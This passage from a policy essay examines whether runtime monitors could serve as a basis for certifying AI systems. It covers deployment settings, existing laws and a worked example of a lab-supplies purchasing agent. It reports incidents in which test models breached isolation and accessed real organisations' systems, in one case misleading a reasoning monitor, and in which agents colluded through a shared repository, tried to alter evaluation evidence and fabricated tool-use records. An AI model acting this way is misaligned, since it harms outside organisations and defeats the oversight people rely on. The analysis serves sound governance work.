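| Hosted service | The developer or cloud company | Attacks spread over several accounts or companies |
| Inside the developer | The developer | Outsiders see little of what happens |
| Customer's own deployment | The host for the model's text, the customer for its actions | Tools that run on the customer's computers |
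| Open weights | Whoever runs the model, or a cloud company that hosts it | Private computers |
| Stolen weights | Nobody, unless the thief uses a cooperative host | The thief controls the whole system |

**Hosted services** are the easiest to monitor because every request passes through the host's computers. For Fable 5 and models at least as capable, Anthropic keeps records of all traffic for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. These records can help it find attacks spread across many requests.

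The same model may have different monitors in different places. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier on 6 August 2026, its own services got the new version before Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms did. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but Anthropic lifted its cybersecurity safeguards for selected security organisations. This is another reason to certify a particular monitored service rather than the model.

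A regulator would also want proof that the approved monitor was running. Protected hardware can produce a signed record of which program it ran, but none of the four companies in Ansari's survey offered this through its main model service. Ansari thinks adding this could take two to three years. A signed certificate for each output, showing which model and input produced it, may need five to ten years of research. Until then, a regulator would depend largely on inspections and the company's own logs.

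**Inside the developer**, models can have more access than any customer would give them. OpenAI's staff use new models that can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now monitors all frontier model output in this setting. Until the summer of 2026, its monitoring didn't cover all training runs and internal uses that involved tools. The company estimates that its newer monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

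No cloud company or customer stands between a developer and its own model, so a regulator would have to require monitoring by law and inspect the records. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documentation should be required before a frontier training run continues. It also acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation would be hard.

**Customers' own deployments** split responsibility between the host and the customer. A host can check the text going into and out of its model, but the customer's software may act on that text on the customer's own computers, for example by deleting a file or moving money. Of the four companies Ansari studied, only OpenAI provided its own isolated environment for running an agent's tools. The others mostly told customers how to build one. Customers who retrain a model can also remove its internal safeguards, although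 the host's external filters may remain in place.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosts, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. The division of duties is sensible, but under it the customer would have to provide the monitor that checks an agent's actions.

**Open weights** are a model's numerical parameters, published so that anyone can download and run the model. A cloud company could monitor an open model that it hosts, but Ansari notes that models on private computers have no shared monitoring. Controls on the chips are the remaining option. Networks that split one request among computers in several countries make enforcement harder still, since each computer may handle only part of the request.

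**Stolen weights** are worse, because the thief has a reason to remove every safeguard. If the thief is a state, 17 of Ansari's 20 mechanisms are inadequate and the other three help only partly. A developer therefore has to prevent the theft. Distillation creates a similar problem without theft, because the new model can gain some of the original's abilities without its monitors. This is one reason Anthropic uses classifiers to look for distillation.

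### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Developers sometimes remove a monitor on purpose. To measure how well a model could attack computer systems, testers switch off the safeguards that would block its attacks and rely instead on isolating the test from the outside world. This isolation failed in several of Anthropic's tests in 2026.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. Neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the tests knew this. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

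Anthropic found the first three incidents in July after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It later reported a fourth, from January, that the first review had missed, so the false assumption had gone unnoticed for about six months. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Anthropic acknowledged that testing without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The mistake was in the first of Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps, the description of the environment. The argument for running the tests depended on the machines being offline, but nobody had checked this properly. A small program could have tried to reach an outside address before each run and cancelled the test if it connected.

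Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the first three. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation also misled the monitor. The error about the environment could therefore have defeated both the isolation and a monitor meant to back it up.

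Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. After further analysis, it concluded that, in addition to the misconfiguration, the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real.

Meta disclosed a similar incident, which it also attributed to a misconfiguration by an outside testing company, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A check for an accidental connection wouldn't have prevented two other incidents. In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. In a British government test, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.

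### How much covering hosted services would help

A supporter of monitor certification can reply that a regulator doesn't need to cover every copy of every model. If the most capable models run mainly on hosted services, monitors there could still prevent much of the harm.

The reply is convincing for accidents. Suppose 90% of agents' work runs on hosted services, the rest is equally risky, and monitors prevent 80% of serious accidents on the hosted part. The total number of serious accidents then falls by 72%, because an accident prevented on one service doesn't move to another.

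Attackers do move to models that no monitor covers. Someone refused by a hosted service can wait for an open model with the same ability and run it without a monitor. Monitors on hosted services therefore mostly delay deliberate misuse, and the length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind. At the end of 2026, that lag appears to be months rather than years.

A delay of months can still be useful if defenders use it. Suppose a new hosted model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and open models will match it in eight months. If software companies need five months to find and fix those flaws, the monitors have protected them for long enough, but if they need a year, attackers have four months to exploit the flaws that remain. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", in which advances in AI may give defenders a temporary advantage. Defences against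 a biological weapon could take much longer to develop than a software update.

The lag also depends on the task. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match the leader's current ability in about two years. If the requirement fell sixfold each year, catching up would take about 15 months. An open developer with more computing power would need less time. Attackers can also improve an existing model's results by running it many times or letting it reason for longer, so a benchmark gap may overstate how long they have to wait.

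Monitors on hosted services also would not have prevented any of the 2026 test incidents, because testers were running the models without the safeguards that customers get. Developers usually use their newest model internally before any customer can, sometimes with access to the company's source code. Monitoring would have to begin during this internal use to cover the strongest models from the start, and only the developer can install monitors there.

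## What a certification scheme built on monitors would require

Lawmakers have mostly written rules for the companies that develop frontier models, not for the models' runtime monitors. The rules require developers to assess serious risks, explain publicly how they manage those risks, and report incidents. None of them lets a developer offer a monitor in place of evidence about the model.

### What the law requires now

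The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Stricter rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", a category that Levy and Perl say begins at 10^25 training operations. According to Depp's *Certified Uncertain*, an essay against government certification, providers of these models must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the code demands extensive measures against misuse.

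The Act has separate rules for applications. A high-risk application, such as one that decides university admissions, will have to pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. Levy and Perl cite research finding that providers will largely certify themselves. The EU has delayed these obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that AI agents aren't automatically high-risk, so an agent that buys office supplies would probably need no assessment.

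US states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028.

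The main federal proposal is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It was still in committee when LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded its status. The bill would require large developers to publish a framework, hire an outside auditor every year and publish their risk assessments by the time they release each new model. The very largest would also need a licensed private verifier to judge at least every six months whether their safeguards were adequate. PolicyRisk, a service that summarises bills, says the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

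| Law | Evaluation | Safeguards | After release | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Required, including simulated attacks | Provider must reduce the risks | Reports of serious incidents | No |
| California SB 53 | By the developer's own published method | Those in the developer's framework | Incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | By the developer's own published method | Those in the developer's framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | No |
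| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | By the developer's own published method | Those in the developer's framework | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| FRONTIER Act, not yet law | By the developer's own method, with published results | Those in the framework, which a verifier judges for the largest developers | Incident reports within 72 hours | No, but the government could suspend a model |

Other federal measures are voluntary. Depp describes a June 2026 executive order that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. In September, six companies signed a White House accord (*AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

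The FRONTIER Act takes some account of monitors. It would require a developer to report a model that deceived the developer to evade monitoring, if this happened outside a test and materially increased a catastrophic risk. But the bill treats safeguards as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it gives no number for either. A scheme that gave credit for monitors would need a more precise standard.

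### Certifying a purchasing agent

An agent with a hard spending cap is about the easiest case for a certification scheme built on monitors. Suppose a university's chemistry department wants an AI agent to order lab supplies.

The department first defines the deployment in its application, listing the payment service, 40 approved suppliers, the staff who can make requests and a limit of $5,000 a month. The authority would approve the whole arrangement for this use, much as an aviation authority approves an aircraft rather than its software.

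The department then identifies the hazards. Gardhouse and colleagues describe experiments in which Anthropic's Claude ran office vending machines. In the first, it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The chemistry department's agent could make similarly poor purchases, overspend, reveal research plans in a note to a supplier or order something dangerous.

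A spending cap prevents overspending and limits what bad purchases can cost, but it doesn't stop the agent from buying a $30 bottle of a dangerous chemical. So the department also restricts the agent to a list of permitted products and removes the notes box from the order form.

Next, the authority sets the tolerable failure rate. Levy and Perl want it to do this before anyone tests the system, so that the judgement about acceptable risk stays separate from the engineering. If the authority allows the monitor to fail on at most one in 10,000 attempts to overspend, testers would need 30,000 attempts without a failure, by the rule of three. This would take a little over eight hours at one attempt a second.

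That rate alone isn't good enough, because a faulty agent might try to overspend 10,000 times in a day. But the check is simple arithmetic, so engineers can prove that it never approves an order over the limit. Testers can then focus on the proof's assumptions, such as that the payment service reports the right balance.

The authority also has to decide how large a loss it will tolerate when the cap works. If 1,000 departments use the same agent, a bad model update could waste all their budgets in the same month, a loss of $5 million. That is a large sum for a university system, but more than 200,000 such agents would have to waste their full budgets at once to exceed the $1 billion of damage from a single incident that the FRONTIER Act treats as catastrophic.

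The authority can now approve the written boundary, which has to specify how spending is counted. The total must include tax, delivery and future payments under any contract. A refund should increase the remaining allowance only when the bank has received the money, not when the agent reports that it returned the goods.

Independent testers then examine the monitor and the fallback. They don't need the AI model for this and can replace it with a program that only tries to overspend, because the cap has to hold no matter what is connected to the monitor. Suppose $400 remains and two orders for $300 arrive at the same moment. A badly written monitor might compare each order with the $400 and approve both, exceeding the cap by $200. A better one sets aside the money for one order before it checks the other.

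The fallback is to hold the order and pass it to a human buyer. Testers might disconnect the payment records to confirm that the monitor holds every order instead of approving them all. They also need to check what happens when a freezer fails at night and the agent has used up its budget. The human buyer should have separate emergency money, or the monitor could lead to losing years of samples.

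Auditing coverage takes more investigation. The agent might spend money without going through the monitor by using a supplier that sends an invoice later or a cloud computing account that charges by the hour. If it can send email, it might place an order that way and leave the department with the bill. Auditors can look for such gaps by comparing the monitor's log with bank statements and suppliers' invoices. Any purchase missing from the log is evidence of a bypass.

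The agent must not be able to edit those records. Depp describes a July 2026 test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate through a shared software repository. Some looked into altering the evidence that evaluators would inspect. Outside investigators found fabricated records of tool use in parts of about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The agent's own log would therefore be poor evidence of coverage, while a bank statement would be much harder for it to falsify.

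The scheme also needs rules for which changes require a new assessment. The department can replace the model without reassessing the cap, because neither the proof nor the tests relied on the old model. The aviation authorities, though, expect manufacturers to reassess safety when they update a learned component. Skipping that step is reasonable here only if the auditors showed that the agent had no other way to spend money, not just that the old model never found one. A change to the monitor would require new tests, and giving the agent email would create a new deployment.

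Once the agent is in use, the department reports every payment over the limit, every purchase missing from the log and every monitor failure. It should also report how many orders the monitor blocks, because a sudden increase after a model update would be an early warning. If 1,000 departments went a year without a breach, giving 12,000 months of use, the rule of three implies that the rate would probably be below one breach in 4,000 months, provided the departments' failures were independent.

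Finally, the authority must be able to withdraw approval. If one purchase bypasses the monitor, it might immediately suspend approval for every department that uses the same payment connection. This would be inconvenient but not dangerous, since the departments could go back to ordering supplies by hand.

This is the strong form of monitor certification for overspending. The certificate wouldn't show that the agent buys the right supplies or gets a good price. The department could judge that for itself, perhaps by trying a few models, and the cap would limit the cost of a poor choice.

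### The same steps for a general assistant

Most of these steps become much harder for a public assistant that can answer any question and use many tools.

| Step | What happens with a general assistant |
|---|---|
| Define the deployment | Fails, because the users and tasks could be almost anyone and anything |
| Identify hazards | Works for some severe hazards, such as help with weapons, but the list can't be complete |
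| Set a tolerable failure rate | The authority can choose a number, but can't easily turn it into a test |
| Approve the boundary | Works for payments and files, fails for harmful advice |
| Test the monitor and fallback | Gives error rates only for the attacks that testers thought of |
| Audit coverage | Works for text on a hosted service, not for what people do with it |
| Control changes | A new model can change the monitor's error rates, so testers must start again |
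| Report incidents | Misses harm that nobody traces to the assistant |
| Withdraw approval | Works for a hosted service, at a high cost to its users, but not for downloaded copies |

The first difficulty is defining which uses the scheme must cover. Ziosi and colleagues explain that standard risk management starts from a system's intended use, and that developers of frontier models must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. They find that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. A regulator could require such a list, but users would keep finding new uses for the assistant.

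An acceptable failure rate is hard to set because it depends on the number of attempts. Suppose the authority decides that an assistant may give serious help to a would-be weapon maker at most once a year. If people make 100 serious attempts a year, the safeguards can fail on at most one attempt in 100. If they make 100,000, the limit is one in 100,000. Nobody knows how many attempts to expect, and the number may rise if word spreads that one has succeeded.

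Incident reports are also weaker evidence. An overpayment appears on a bank statement, but harm from bad advice may be impossible to trace to a chat. A year without reports could mean that no serious failures occurred or that nobody recognised them.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain why approval works better for some products than others. Their main example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can refuse to approve a new medicine after reviewing trials that the manufacturer had to run. The system works partly because the agency can identify the product and the company, knows how to measure the most likely harms, and would usually notice an unapproved drug on the market. For example, researchers know that many drugs can damage the liver, so they look for this in trials.

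The purchasing agent meets most of these conditions. Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier models often don't, because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many organisations help develop and deploy a model. They think better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could reduce some of these problems.

A regulator could still treat the parts of a general assistant differently. The payment tool could have a spending cap, which would require no evidence about the model, as in the chemistry department. For advice on biology or computer security, the regulator could give the monitor some credit but also require tests of the model. This would cost more than issuing a single certificate, but it would avoid counting a reliable spending cap as evidence that the advice was safer.

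### Evaluations that a monitor cannot replace

Someone has to determine which harmful advice the monitor must catch, and this depends on what the model can do. If a model can't find new flaws in software, its developer has little reason to filter requests to do so, but the developer needs that filter before releasing a successor that can.

*The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional story by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how a regulator might check this. In it, a company gives the government 45 days' notice before using a new model internally. Government testers then have 30 days to examine a version without its safeguards, so that trained refusals don't hide what the model can do. They get further on cyberattacks than the company's own testers did, which shows that the model is over a threshold the company thought it was just below. The company then has to add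 safeguards before its staff can use the model.

The story is invented, so it isn't evidence that such testing would work. But it illustrates a good use of evaluation, which is to look for dangerous abilities that call for a monitor.

Evaluators would also have to supply realistic test cases, ideally from harmful replies that the model itself gave despite its training. They would have to collect new examples for each major version.

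Evaluators must also find out whether the model tries to get past its monitor. The cap on the chemistry department's agent would hold even if the model tried, but a monitor that reads text or reasoning might miss much more. If evaluators catch the model hiding its plans, the regulator should give the monitor less credit or none. A weaker model used as the fallback also needs its own evaluation.

A monitor-based scheme for general assistants would still require model evaluation, but it might make evaluation more manageable by narrowing its scope. Testers would look for abilities that need monitoring and for ways to evade the monitors, and would no longer have to show that the model was safe in every respect.

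### A release that depended on the monitor

Anthropic made a decision of this kind in 2026, when it paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed the pause on 30 November and wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

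The pause shows that a company can make a monitor a condition of release even when this delays its products. It also counts against the strong form of monitor certification for general-purpose models. Anthropic judged that more capable models needed classifiers that met a higher standard, which makes sense because a request the classifier misses can do more harm if the model gives a better answer. So the company can't know what standard the monitor must meet without evaluating the model.

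Anthropic set its own standard and chose to wait for better filters. A public scheme would have to set the standard in advance and name who measures compliance. It would also have to apply to competitors, because otherwise a company that waited could lose customers to one that didn't.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic has begun to allow. These evaluators would be well placed to audit coverage because they could see which internal uses of a model had no monitor.

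### Who should decide

People who favour external runtime checks can cite the purchasing agent as a success, because after one approval the department could use each new model as soon as it came out. Bloomfield and Rushby, who recommend that engineers consider highly assured guards for learned components, would still want a hazard analysis for each application. A guard would save less work in more open-ended applications.

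Supporters of approval before release want the government to be able to stop a model that is too dangerous for its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called in June for mandatory tests of risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Carpenter and Ezell note that a veto also leads companies to test more, because the regulator's standard is usually higher than their own, and gives them a reason to be honest, because they will need approval for future products.

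A veto over models would protect the public from some dangers that monitors miss, such as theft of a model's weights. But it would do little to help the chemistry department, which needs to know whether its payment system works. The government could require the most capable models to be reviewed for severe risks and approved, and separately approve monitors for particular uses. Companies would then face two procedures, though approving a spending cap could be quick and cheap.

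People also disagree about who should do the checking. Private verifiers may understand the technology better than a government agency and can update their methods faster. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license them, and Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, welcomed the bill. According to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers, Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five verifiers, whose certification would help companies in court but not fully protect them. A California bill that would have protected companies from liability failed.

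The essay's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, who might be lenient to keep their customers. The FRONTIER Act has rules against conflicts of interest, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Those rules would help, but the developer would still hire the verifier. The danger is smaller when the test has a clear answer. A verifier can't easily excuse a payment monitor that approved $5,200 against a $5,000 limit, but it can much more easily be generous in judging whether a chatbot's safeguards are "adequate".

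The AI Frontiers essay would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risked their own money on the assessment. This could work well for the purchasing agent, because an insurer would know the largest possible loss from overspending. Insurers would find it much harder to price a small chance that an assistant helps start an epidemic. The damage could exceed what any insurer can pay, and there are no past claims to estimate the risk from.

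Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with safety regulations. He also argues, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that liability alone isn't enough. If a monitor scheme followed this approach, a certificate could serve as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence.

Depp opposes certification altogether. He argues that no finite set of tests can show how a changing system will behave with every user and tool, and that the public may mistake a government certificate for a guarantee. Large companies can also afford audits and lawyers more easily than start-ups, so a safety rule may protect them from competition. He would prefer developers to test and monitor their systems continuously, and whoever controls each risk to be responsible for it.

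His argument about testing is strong against certifying a general assistant as safe, but weaker against certifying only that an agent can't spend more than $5,000 a month, because engineers can prove most of that second claim. His concern about cost applies to both, but a regulator could reduce it by approving a standard payment monitor that any company could use. The certificate would also need clearly stated limits, or a customer might assume that a "certified" purchasing agent was good at purchasing.

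Some critics think all of these proposals start too late. *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, written by a member of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. An agent that escaped from a developer's computers during training could do harm before any authority had seen an application for approval. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by making verifiers consider a developer's internal use of its models, but developers could still train a model without permission.
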